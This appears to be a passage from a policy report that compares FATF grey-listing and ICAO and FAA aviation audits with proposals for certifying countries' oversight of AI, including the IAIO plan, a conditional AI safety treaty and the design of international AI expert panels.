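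FATF can move a country to its black list if the country refuses to commit or makes too little progress. It then calls on governments to make their banks run extra checks on business with that country and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing the branches of the country's banks. In October 2026 North Korea and Iran faced countermeasures and Myanmar faced extra checks, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

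FATF asks for much less when it grey-lists a country. Governments only have to consider FATF's findings when they assess risks, and banks should not cut off whole classes of customers, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial regulator Finanssivalvonta. FATF cannot impose sanctions itself, as the Philippine research group IBON points out in *PH exits FATF grey list*. Much of the pressure comes from banks, which may ask customers in a grey-listed country more questions, charge them more or drop them, although private firms have almost no say in FATF's decision to list the country.

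### Monaco's four years

Moneyval, the Council of Europe body that evaluates countries that are not FATF members, published a critical report on Monaco in January 2023, under the rules of the previous evaluation round. Monaco had a large financial sector for its size and few convictions for money laundering. It changed many of its laws over the following year, but FATF still grey-listed it in June 2024.

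Its action plan was mostly about using those laws. Monaco had to ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets, hire more investigating judges and prosecutors, and punish money laundering more severely. In 2025 the European Union added Monaco to its own high-risk list, so banks in the EU must make the extra checks that FATF does not require for grey-listed countries.

By June 2026 Monaco had received a preliminary pass but still needed a site visit (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Such a visit normally takes two days, and at least five reviewers meet officials, private firms and a minister to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF took Monaco off the list on October 30, after 28 months on it (Brodie, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*, 2026).

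Removal from FATF's grey list means that a country has carried out its action plan. FATF leaves lesser weaknesses for the next full evaluation, so Reuters was too generous in calling removal "a clean bill of health" for Monaco and three other countries (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). An AI panel that withdrew a country's certificate could copy the action plan by telling the country exactly what it had to do to get the certificate back, as FATF told Monaco what it had to do to get off the list.

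The same process has worked less well elsewhere. At the October meeting, FATF warned Vietnam, grey-listed since 2023, that it would consider further steps unless reforms sped up. Iran has failed to address most of its action plan since 2016. It already faces heavy sanctions for other reasons, so it has less to gain from leaving the list than a small country that depends partly on foreign money.

### What grey-listing costs

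The best-known estimate comes from a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). The effect of listing is hard to measure because FATF tends to list countries with other problems, such as political instability, that also put off investors. Kida and Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. From a large set of economic and political variables, they used machine learning to select those that best predicted capital flows or listing, and then controlled for them.

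They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was added to the grey list. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites two earlier studies: one found a fall of up to 10% in payments from abroad, and the other found a fall of about 16% in cross-border bank liabilities.

More recent work suggests that the effect is smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in April 2026, estimates that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A fall that lasted all year would be the same share of annual GDP, roughly a sixth to a third of the IMF figure. The paper also compares inflows just before and just after FATF publishes a decision. A country's politics and banks rarely change much in those few weeks, so a sudden drop is probably due to the announcement. This method gives a fall of 1.2 to 1.4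 percentage points, but it may miss some of the damage because investors can see a bad evaluation coming and leave early.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024) found no effect of listing on cross-border bank liabilities or on foreign purchases of shares and bonds. A 2019 study by the political scientist Julia Morse had found that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities, but it included only ten listed countries, and the effect disappeared when Case-Ruchala and Nance added the rest. They did not test the IMF result directly.

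Averages also hide big differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024, and fDi Intelligence reports that its appeal to investors was largely unharmed. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), which also tries to separate the effect of listing from other events, warns that a correlation between listing and a change does not prove that listing caused it.

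Listing probably reduces inflows to a typical country, but by much less than 7.6% of GDP. A government that has read the IMF paper may still hurry to pass reforms, since it won't know in advance whether it will fare as the Emirates did.

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. FATF has removed more than 80 countries from its lists after they made reforms. Some would have made them anyway, but Morse also found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones, especially if they depended heavily on international finance. Case-Ruchala and Nance's criticism concerns her financial results, so governments may have been responding to fears of greater financial harm than they actually experienced.

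### ICAO's safety audits

ICAO has 193 member countries and works under the 1944 Chicago Convention. This treaty obliges each country to accept the pilot licences and airworthiness certificates that other members issue, provided they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Spain, for example, relies on Peru's regulator to supervise a Peruvian airline that flies to Madrid, so it has good reason to want that regulator checked. ICAO has checked national regulators through compulsory audits since 1999.

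Auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system:

| Critical element | What auditors want to know |
|---|---|
| Aviation law | Does somebody have the legal power to regulate aviation? |
| Operating regulations | Do the detailed rules meet ICAO's standards? |
| Organisation | Does the regulator have the structure and money it needs? |
| Technical staff | Does it have enough qualified inspectors? |
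| Guidance and tools | Do inspectors have manuals, equipment and safety information? |
| Licensing and certification | Must airlines and pilots prove they meet the rules before they start? |
| Surveillance | Does the regulator keep inspecting them afterwards? |
| Solving safety problems | Does it make sure that someone fixes what inspectors find? |

The first five rows describe a system that a country could set up and never use. The last three describe how the regulator uses it, so ICAO's method resembles FATF's division between compliance and effectiveness. The list would need very little rewriting for an AI regulator.

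Auditors work through several hundred standard questions. They read records and interview the regulator's staff, then visit some airlines and airports to see whether its inspections are any good. The country's overall score is

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

If 800 questions apply to a country and its answers to 600 are satisfactory, it scores 75%. The world average is roughly 70%. ICAO also publishes a score for each critical element, so anyone can see whether a country has good laws but too few inspectors. The overall score is cruder, because an outdated manual can lower it as much as a missing inspection programme.

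A country with weaknesses submits a plan to correct them. ICAO used to rely on occasional full audits, but since 2013 it has monitored countries continuously. Governments update their own answers, and ICAO uses these and other information to decide where to send auditors. This keeps the results more current at a reasonable cost, though ICAO has to trust more of what governments report between visits.

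If a regulator lets an airline operate below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international flights, auditors can raise a "significant safety concern" without waiting for a plan. The country has a couple of weeks to respond before an ICAO committee decides whether to confirm the concern. If it does, ICAO warns other governments, and tells the public if the problem remains after 90 days.

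Thailand went through this process after auditors found in January 2015 that its regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that March, before ICAO published its warning in June. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and made its airlines qualify again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. An AI panel would need a similar fast procedure, because FATF's 18 months would be far too slow if a regulator were approving dangerous models. Waiting 90 days to warn the public, as ICAO does, would also be hard to defend if people were already using such a model.

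### How the United States turns a rating into fewer flights

ICAO's member governments can ban an airline, although ICAO itself cannot. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later, the FAA began assessing whether countries whose airlines fly to the United States supervise those airlines properly. The FAA uses ICAO's standards and concentrates on those for flight crews, airline operations and aircraft maintenance.

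A country in Category 1 meets the standards. If the FAA puts a country in Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own names. The FAA also inspects the aircraft more often when they land. The EU has a harsher system that can ban all of a country's airlines.

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. During those 28 months, Mexican airlines could not open new US routes, while US airlines could keep expanding in Mexico. Delta had to stop selling seats under its own name on flights by its partner Aeromexico. The FAA had found fault with Mexico's regulator, so even careful airlines lost business. That is harsh on the airlines, but it gives powerful companies a reason to lobby their government for a better regulator. A country's AI developers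 might do the same if a poor rating kept them out of a large market.

The effect can last for years, as it did for Thailand. The FAA downgraded the country in December 2015 and did not restore its Category 1 rating until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO had withdrawn its warning. ICAO had confirmed that Thailand had fixed one urgent problem, whereas the FAA wanted the whole oversight system to meet the standards. Similarly, a country could satisfy an AI panel and still be shut out of a foreign market, unless other governments had agreed in advance to accept the panel's decision.

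### Compliance on paper

Countries can pass the laws assessors want and then do little to enforce them. FATF added effectiveness ratings in 2013 largely for this reason, and as another safeguard it visits countries before removing them from the grey list. But assessors mostly count what governments do, such as prosecutions and seizures, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept or seize between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, while the rules directly cost businesses $200 billion to $400 billion a year. These figures do not measure how much crime the rules deter, but if deterrence is weak, the rules achieve little for the money spent.

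Reporting to assessors also takes time. AML Intelligence notes that the officials who write a country's progress reports are often the same people who are supposed to carry out its reforms. This would be an even bigger problem for an AI regulator with a dozen technical staff.

A high ICAO score does not guarantee good oversight either. The United States scored about 90% in a 2007 audit, ten years before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. The audit could establish that the country had laws, inspectors and procedures, but it could not predict how FAA managers would handle one aircraft. A panel that certified a country's AI oversight would have the same limitation, so it would need to examine some of the regulator's individual decisions.

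### Leniency towards powerful countries

FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, but FATF has not done so. The consensus rule that stops a country's allies from improving its report also applies to public listing statements, so Russia's allies in the plenary can block its listing.

Large economies have other advantages. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for how well it could identify the owners of companies, but the country's other results kept it off the grey list. FATF has never grey-listed a G7 member. This may be partly because rich countries have more money for regulators and police.

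FATF sometimes lists its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also downgraded the aviation ratings of friendly countries such as Israel, India and Mexico. But the FAA does not rate itself, and nobody has tested what would happen if a smaller country tried to restrict American airlines in the same way.

### Harm to poor countries and charities

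Poor countries have fewer trained investigators and can least afford to lose foreign money. In 2025, FATF's two lists included 12 African countries and only three jurisdictions from the richer Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) accepts that low-income countries are overrepresented but argues that this is changing.

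FATF changed its criteria for placing countries under active review in October 2024. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries, and countries with a money supply above $10 billion. The poorest countries can stay out of active review if the reviewers agree that they pose no significant risk. Otherwise, they normally get two years to improve instead of one.

The first results under the new rules are encouraging. FATF grey-listed Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June (FATF, 2026). None of these four countries is in Africa, whereas four of the six it removed in June and October are. But FATF had listed those six under the old criteria and removed them because they made reforms, so it is too early to credit the new rules with all of the change.

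Charities have also complained about the effects of FATF's rules. FATF used to describe non-profits as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some governments used its rules as an excuse to restrict groups they disliked. Banks also closed the accounts of charities working in dangerous places. FATF has since rewritten the rule to cover only non-profits at real risk, and in its statements it asks banks not to disrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home. AMLP Forum describes a new FATF process for dealing with unintended harm to non-profits.

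These changes help with governments more than with banks. A bank that earns $500 a year from a small charity has little reason to spend $2,000 checking the charity's payments, whatever FATF recommends. Any scheme that leaves enforcement to private companies will have this problem. If a country lost its AI certificate, a cloud provider might find it easier to drop every customer there, including hospitals and universities, than to work out which ones were risky.

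### Rules made by few and applied to many

FATF's 40 members write standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have to follow. Regional bodies can send delegates to its meetings, and experts from their member countries help review grey-listed countries. FATF has also started to invite individual countries as guests. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya in that role in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). Guests can contribute to the discussion, but this only modestly addresses the objection, because they are still not members when FATF makes decisions.

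ICAO's rules have broader backing than FATF's. Almost every country is a member, and the members elect a council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. Airlines, airports and pilots' associations send experts to help draft the standards. A country that cannot meet a standard may notify ICAO of the difference, and other countries may then refuse to recognise the affected certificates. FATF has no comparable opt-out. Allowing such exceptions in an AI scheme would probably attract more countries, but foreign governments would have to check the exceptions before relying on a certificate.

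## The proposed International AI Organization to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), an AI counterpart to FATF and ICAO. The IAIO would examine how well each country regulates AI and certify those that meet a shared minimum standard. Members would bar imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries the specialised chips that developers need.

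The 12 authors include researchers from Oxford and Cambridge and two Microsoft employees. They wanted a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. That timeline was ambitious but not absurd, since the talks that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944 took about a month. Britain hosted an AI safety summit in late 2023, but three years later the IAIO is still only a proposal.

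### Why certify countries instead of companies

A thorough test of a frontier model can reveal how its developer trained it. If international staff ran the tests, a government could use its seat in the organisation to learn a rival's secrets, as some countries may have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under the proposed International AI Organization, each country's own regulator would inspect its companies and act as a "firewall" for their secrets. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to respond to violations faster than an international body could. Countries could keep different laws as long as those laws met the organisation's minimum standards.

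The disadvantage is that IAIO staff might never see a frontier model. They would depend on a regulator whose government may badly want its one successful AI company to win. ICAO's audits have the same weakness, as the 737 MAX showed.

### What a country would need for a certificate

The IAIO would write its standards with national regulators, companies and academics, and then judge countries against them. It would check whether a country had adopted the required rules and could enforce them, and probably whether they achieved a set of results, as FATF does. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues sketch a system of three licences:

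- A developer would need a licence to build and release any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. It would describe the training plan, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks.
- A company would need a licence to train models above a set amount of computation, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules.
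- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence. It could not serve unlicensed AI companies, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

The threshold for models is low. The EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models start ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues, and other proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Who keeps the threshold up to date matters more than the exact number. More seriously, the first licence would let a developer evaluate its own model, so a country could meet this part of the standard without requiring independent testing.

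Secrecy would also make the standards harder to write. To set a computation threshold well, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods are, and a developer that had just made its training ten times more efficient would not want to announce it. Trager and colleagues would borrow the IAEA's practice of letting governments share intelligence with its head and a few trusted staff. They add that a government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, but accept that this would persuade fewer people.

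Small countries could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for them, while their own courts and ministries imposed any penalties. This would spare them the cost of building a technical agency and make the results more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to inspecting lifts, where a certificate signed by the building's owner would reassure few people. But the countries with the most important developers would be the least likely to invite foreign inspectors, so the IAIO would mostly inspect less important companies.

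### Why countries might join

Members of the organisation could trade AI products with one another, and their developers would all face the same minimum rules, so governments would have less reason to weaken their rules to help their own companies. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start the organisation and that trade pressure could then bring in the rest.

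An optional rule in the plan would make the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, every member would already have the ban in its own law, so punishment would be the default, and a member that kept buying from an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. The rule also makes the organisation fragile, because if one or two very large markets left, others could follow. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

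They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others that found most international treaties have not had their intended effects, but treaties on trade and finance have done better. They also point to the records of the organizations their proposal is modeled on. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose enormously, and the share of countries that complied with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure is strong evidence for country certification, because aircraft and engines improved hugely after 1944, and the FATF figure measures compliance with its rules, not how much money criminals launder.

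### What happens when a country loses its certificate

Suppose a mid-sized member country hosts one frontier developer, which is falling behind its competitors. Under pressure from ministers, the national regulator licenses the company's newest model without reading the safety test results.

The IAIO might discover this at its next audit of the regulator, or through a warning from another government. The IAIO could also compare the country's licences with a register of who owns advanced chips, an option Trager and colleagues suggest. But if the regulator had falsified its files, the IAIO would have no right to test the model itself unless the country had agreed to direct inspections. The developer could also have split the training among several data centres, each too small to need a licence. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators look at where chips are and the speed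 of the connections between them.

If the IAIO withdrew a country's certificate, a developer based there could no longer legally sell its models in member countries. The proposal includes no notice period or appeal process. A year to improve, as FATF allows, would be too long if a dangerous model were on sale, but an immediate ban would be harsh if the regulator had merely lost some staff. The developer might have done nothing wrong, like the Mexican airlines that could not open new US routes. It could train its next model in a certified country, under an effective regulator. That would be good for safety, and the prospect of losing the developer would give the home government a strong reason to reform.

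If a country lost its certificate, a hospital abroad that used a model from one of that country's developers to read scans would have to replace the model, perhaps in a few days. The suggested import rule requires that any AI involved in developing a product was trained in a certified country, but it leaves unclear how to treat a model trained before the country lost its certificate. Governments could order cloud and payment companies to stop dealing with the developer. A determined customer could still reach the model through a reseller in a country outside the scheme, and customs officers would have no physical goods to inspect.

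The chip ban would work more slowly. Few countries make the equipment and parts for advanced chips, so a few exporters could cut off most of the supply if they all joined the scheme. They could agree not to sell what another member had refused to sell, as governments already do for some weapons technology. But the chips already in the country would keep working for years, and smugglers could bring in more. The developer might also rent computing power abroad. Data centres in member countries could not serve an unlicensed company, but the plan leaves open whether they should accept a licence from a regulator that had just failed its audit.

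The developer would therefore feel the loss of sales almost at once and the loss of chips much later. If its government cared more about having the model than selling it, for example because the army wanted it, perhaps neither loss would be enough.

### Tracing AI in traded goods

Blocking a chatbot is easier than finding out whether a company used one to design a brake. A car contains parts from hundreds of suppliers. An engineer at any of them might have asked an AI model for help, and the brake would look the same as one designed without it.

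Trager and colleagues point to certified timber. A buyer can't tell from a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so auditors follow the wood from one certified company to the next. Digital marks can similarly record where a file came from. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The comparison with timber is limited because a supplier can use a model for five minutes without leaving a trace, while somebody has to deliver a plank.

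A narrower rule would be much easier to enforce. Members could ban direct sales of uncertified models and of products that contain them, such as robots, but allow products that the models only helped to design or make, such as brakes. The rule wouldn't cover all the trade involving uncertified models, but most of the danger from a frontier model comes from people being able to use it, and very little comes from the products it helped to create.

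### Trade law

World trade rules limit when countries can ban imports. Countries may restrict goods and services to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse to protect their own industry. They may also take measures they consider necessary for their essential security. A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade favours measures based on international standards, so an IAIO standard would make a ban easier to defend.

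A ban might still have to pass what lawyers call a necessity test. Trade judges would consider:

1. how important the public interest is
2. how much the ban contributes to protecting it
3. how much trade the ban restricts
4. whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think their plan would probably pass if the controls effectively reduced the risks from AI. Protecting people from catastrophe is important enough. But a country whose careful developer had lost its market could argue, on the fourth point, that members should test that developer's model instead of banning everything from the country. A ban on ordinary goods that someone had designed with AI would also be hard to justify on the second point. The narrower rule is therefore easier to defend legally, as well as easier to enforce.

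### Military projects and open models

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Private companies were building most of the leading models, and US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Arms control is also slow and often fails, so they didn't want civilian rules to wait for it. They hope armies, which buy a lot of civilian technology, would gradually adopt civilian safety standards.

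These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but a government that expected its favourite developer to fail a review could still move the project into its defence ministry and keep the country's certificate. The IAIO could at least require a full civilian review before any model from a military programme went on sale, and count the chips in military data centres when it judged whether a country's figures made sense.

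Open models are a particular problem for the trade bans, because once a developer in an uncertified country has published a model, people in member countries can download it without buying anything. Running a model also takes far less computing than training one, so many more people could use it than could have built it. The licensing system deals with this before release by having regulators control access to a model and prevent unauthorised copying. That requires a competent regulator, which an uncertified country probably doesn't have. Trager and colleagues suggest that the major powers share an interest in keeping open models from helping small groups to threaten them. If so, the powers might agree on when to stop a release even if they agreed on little else.

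### When a powerful country refuses

The plan depends most on the countries with the strongest AI industries. Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers disagree more about AI than about aviation. They would offer the most advanced countries more say in running the IAIO and leave company secrets with national regulators. If that failed, a group of friendly countries could start without the others. It could agree faster and share information more freely, but countries outside it would have less reason to respect its standards.

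If the United States joined and later refused an audit, the other members would in theory have to give up American models. That is hard to imagine, because governments worried about losing access to American AI will not readily ban it over a refused audit. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the reaction abroad was alarm. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE, who said that Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country needed to "build out and diversify".

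The IAIO would probably have real power over mid-sized countries but very little over the United States or China. FATF, for comparison, has never grey-listed a G7 member. The IAIO could still be worth having because it might stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules, but it would not protect anyone from a reckless developer in a country too important to punish.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

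Scholefield and colleagues want governments to check models more directly. Their treaty is conditional in that it would cover only models above a computing threshold and would let development continue unless a model posed an unacceptable risk. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models at intervals during development, with access to some or all of the models' internal workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member countries would have to make sure the developer paused.

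| | International AI Organization | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | IAIO staff judge countries, and national regulators judge companies | Government institutes test models, and accredited private firms can audit security and governance |
| Who appoints them | The IAIO's board could elect its staff | Governments run the institutes |
| Who pays | Undecided | Undecided |
| What they may inspect | Laws, regulators and enforcement, with companies optional | Models during development, companies' practices and data centres |
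| What a bad finding can lead to | Import bans and perhaps a loss of chips | A pause in development |

The treaty has two advantages over the IAIO. It would ideally cover military models, and it would apply before a dangerous model was finished, whereas the IAIO might learn of a bad decision long after the model's release. The treaty also provides more ways to find hidden projects. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report each customer's computing use. Governments could trace chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centres with satellites, and inspect sites at short notice, as chemical weapons inspectors can. These methods are better for finding a data centre than for determining what runs inside it. Chips that could report their own use would help, but they need more research, and owners might have to replace or modify their existing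 chips.

Secrecy is still a problem, however. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. A British official, for example, would have to rely on an American institute's assessment of American models. Someone would need to check that each institute was competent and free from political pressure. Trager and colleagues designed the IAIO to do a similar job, so the two plans would work better together than either would alone.

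The treaty proposal also explains less convincingly than the IAIO plan why countries would sign. The treaty needs both the United States and China, and its authors accept that governments may not agree until AI has done visible harm. They regard trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives, and the IAIO plan already explains how trade could work as one.

### Existing grades for countries

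Nobody yet certifies countries' AI oversight, but the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses it in 24 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. Researchers at two Beijing institutions led the writing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-author of the IAIO proposal, was one of three co-leads. Contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese AI companies.

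The assessment does cover independent verification. The researchers look for six facts about each country:

- the law requires some AI systems to pass an outside or official assessment before use
- the government runs or recognises an evaluation or certification scheme, which may be voluntary
- the national accreditation body covers certificates for how organisations manage AI
- at least some organisations in the country have obtained an AI certificate
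- someone must supervise or reassess AI systems already in use
- since 2024, officials have published findings on particular systems or organisations

Each answer is yes or no, and the combination gives a grade:

| Grade | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Compulsory assessment, a scheme or accreditation, continuing supervision and published findings |
| A | Compulsory assessment or an official scheme, plus supervision or published findings |
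| B | Compulsory assessment, an official scheme or accreditation, or else certified organisations plus supervision |
| C | Certified organisations only |
| D | Not enough for a C |

More than 40% of the countries earned an S or an A, but a country could get an A with a voluntary scheme that had published one finding about a recruitment tool. The criteria don't cover whether an assessor has ever examined a frontier model, who pays the assessor or whether the assessor has failed anyone. An assessment by a government department also counts towards the top grade, so a country can do well on "independent verification" with assessors who report to a minister.

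The researchers used only public documents and made no visits. They recorded a "no" when they found no evidence, so a secretive country could score worse than it deserves. They left out military AI and gave no overall scores or rankings. The grades are roughly comparable to FATF's ratings of whether a country has the right laws, but they don't cover whether those laws work, which FATF judges separately. An IAIO could use the grades to decide what to ask a government first, but they would be a poor basis for a trade ban.

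The other results suggest that many regulators would struggle with an audit today. Only about a fifth of the countries had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy risky AI, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents.

### Rival coalitions

Governments would also have to agree on whose criteria to use. On June 17, 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis urged leaders at the G7 summit in France to form a US-led coalition that would shape international AI rules and standards. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada agreed and Sam Altman called for an international testing forum, but the closed-door lunch produced no binding commitments. G7 leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

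A coalition like this could become the small founding group that Trager and colleagues had in mind. It would include some of the most important developers and could start with countries that already trust one another. But that trust was strained when the executives spoke, days after Washington had cut off foreign users. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) describes global rules that increasingly reflect American strategic interests. If the United States could remove a country's access for reasons unrelated to safety, a safety certificate would be worth much less to that country.

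A month later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, according to the World Internet Conference. These aims are far too general to use as a certification standard, and an organisation for cooperation need not certify anyone. It could still give countries outside the American coalition another place to write standards, and perhaps another source of approval.

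If both groups certified countries, a government that failed one review could turn to the other, as banks once looked for a more generous rating agency. Two sets of trade bans would also divide the market without necessarily making any model safer. The groups could limit these problems by agreeing on a few narrow criteria, such as tests for help with biological weapons, and leaving issues like privacy and political speech to each country. Trager and colleagues likewise think a global minimum standard could exist alongside stricter rules among allies.

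Even narrow criteria need compatible tests, so the World Internet Conference recommends that countries compare methods and test models jointly before recognising one another's results. Several national institutes have already run joint tests, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for recognising foreign certificates, settling disputes over them and enforcing decisions across borders.

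## Who should sit on a panel and how it should vote

A group of people would have to decide whether a developer or a country met the criteria, whichever countries wrote them. The European Union and the United Nations both appointed scientific panels on AI in 2026, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted committees of outside experts for decades. All three can only advise, but they offer some evidence about whom to appoint and how to handle members' conflicts of interest.

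| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | FDA advisory committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 60 experts, mostly academics | 40 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government | About 15 people per meeting, half of them temporary members |
| Who appoints them | European Commission | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The FDA or the US health secretary |
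| Who pays | European Commission | The UN and voluntary donors | US government |
| What they may inspect | Company information that the Commission agrees to request | Existing research | Evidence from the company and FDA staff |
| What a bad finding can lead to | The Commission may investigate the model | Nothing directly | The FDA usually withholds approval, at least for a while |

### The EU panel and its alerts

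The EU panel helps the Commission's AI Office enforce the EU's AI law, mainly for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed its members on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission selects experts through an open call for renewable two-year terms. The panel must include one to three nationals of each EU country, as long as qualified people apply.

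During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules. But the regulation sets no waiting period before or after the term, so an engineer could leave a developer, join the panel a week later, and return to the developer when the term ends.

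The regulation also has no rule for experts whose organisations work with a developer. Marius Hobbhahn, whom the European Commission lists as a member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has an agreement to study OpenAI's models from the inside. That isn't evidence of bias, and the Commission can keep members with a conflict off a particular task. Excluding the people who have examined frontier models most closely would also be odd. But a panel that issued certificates would still need a clear rule, because a developer that was refused one could challenge the decision by pointing to a member's work for a competitor.

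If members think a model poses a serious risk, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". This takes a majority of the whole panel, or at least 31 of the 60 members. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or take stronger measures, such as asking the developer to withdraw it. It can also close the alert without acting.

To get confidential information from a company, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary. Only that member and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read what the company supplies. The panel could therefore vote on an alert when only three members have seen the most important evidence. The rules provide pay only for work the AI Office requests, which weakens the incentive for experts to prepare alerts about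 dangers the office has overlooked.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes an annual report that summarises research on civilian AI without telling governments what to do. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General drew up the list of members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

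The UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which voted against it with Paraguay, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that Ukraine abstained because it believed the expert Russia nominated helped manage a state-owned bank. Governments voted on the whole list, so Ukraine couldn't reject a single candidate. This stops a government from vetoing any expert it dislikes, but the panel must then deal with a real conflict of interest after the appointment. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but has no rule for when they should step aside. The panel has to write its own procedures from scratch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

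The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report named the panel's donors but included no declarations of interest from individual members. The report also said that "no member endorses every point" without explaining who disagreed about what. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for excluding a member from a case. This criticism comes from a supporter, since Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

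Yoshua Bengio also sits on both panels. He co-chairs the UN panel and helped write the plan for frontier AI audits. Miles Brundage, the plan's lead author, sits on the EU panel, and its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the IAIO proposal, as chair. These are sensible choices, but agreement between two panels is weaker evidence when the same few people sit on both or wrote the proposals the panels assess.

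### Financial ties on FDA committees

FDA committees vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many members have worked with drug companies, so researchers can check whether members with these ties are more likely to vote in a drug's favour.

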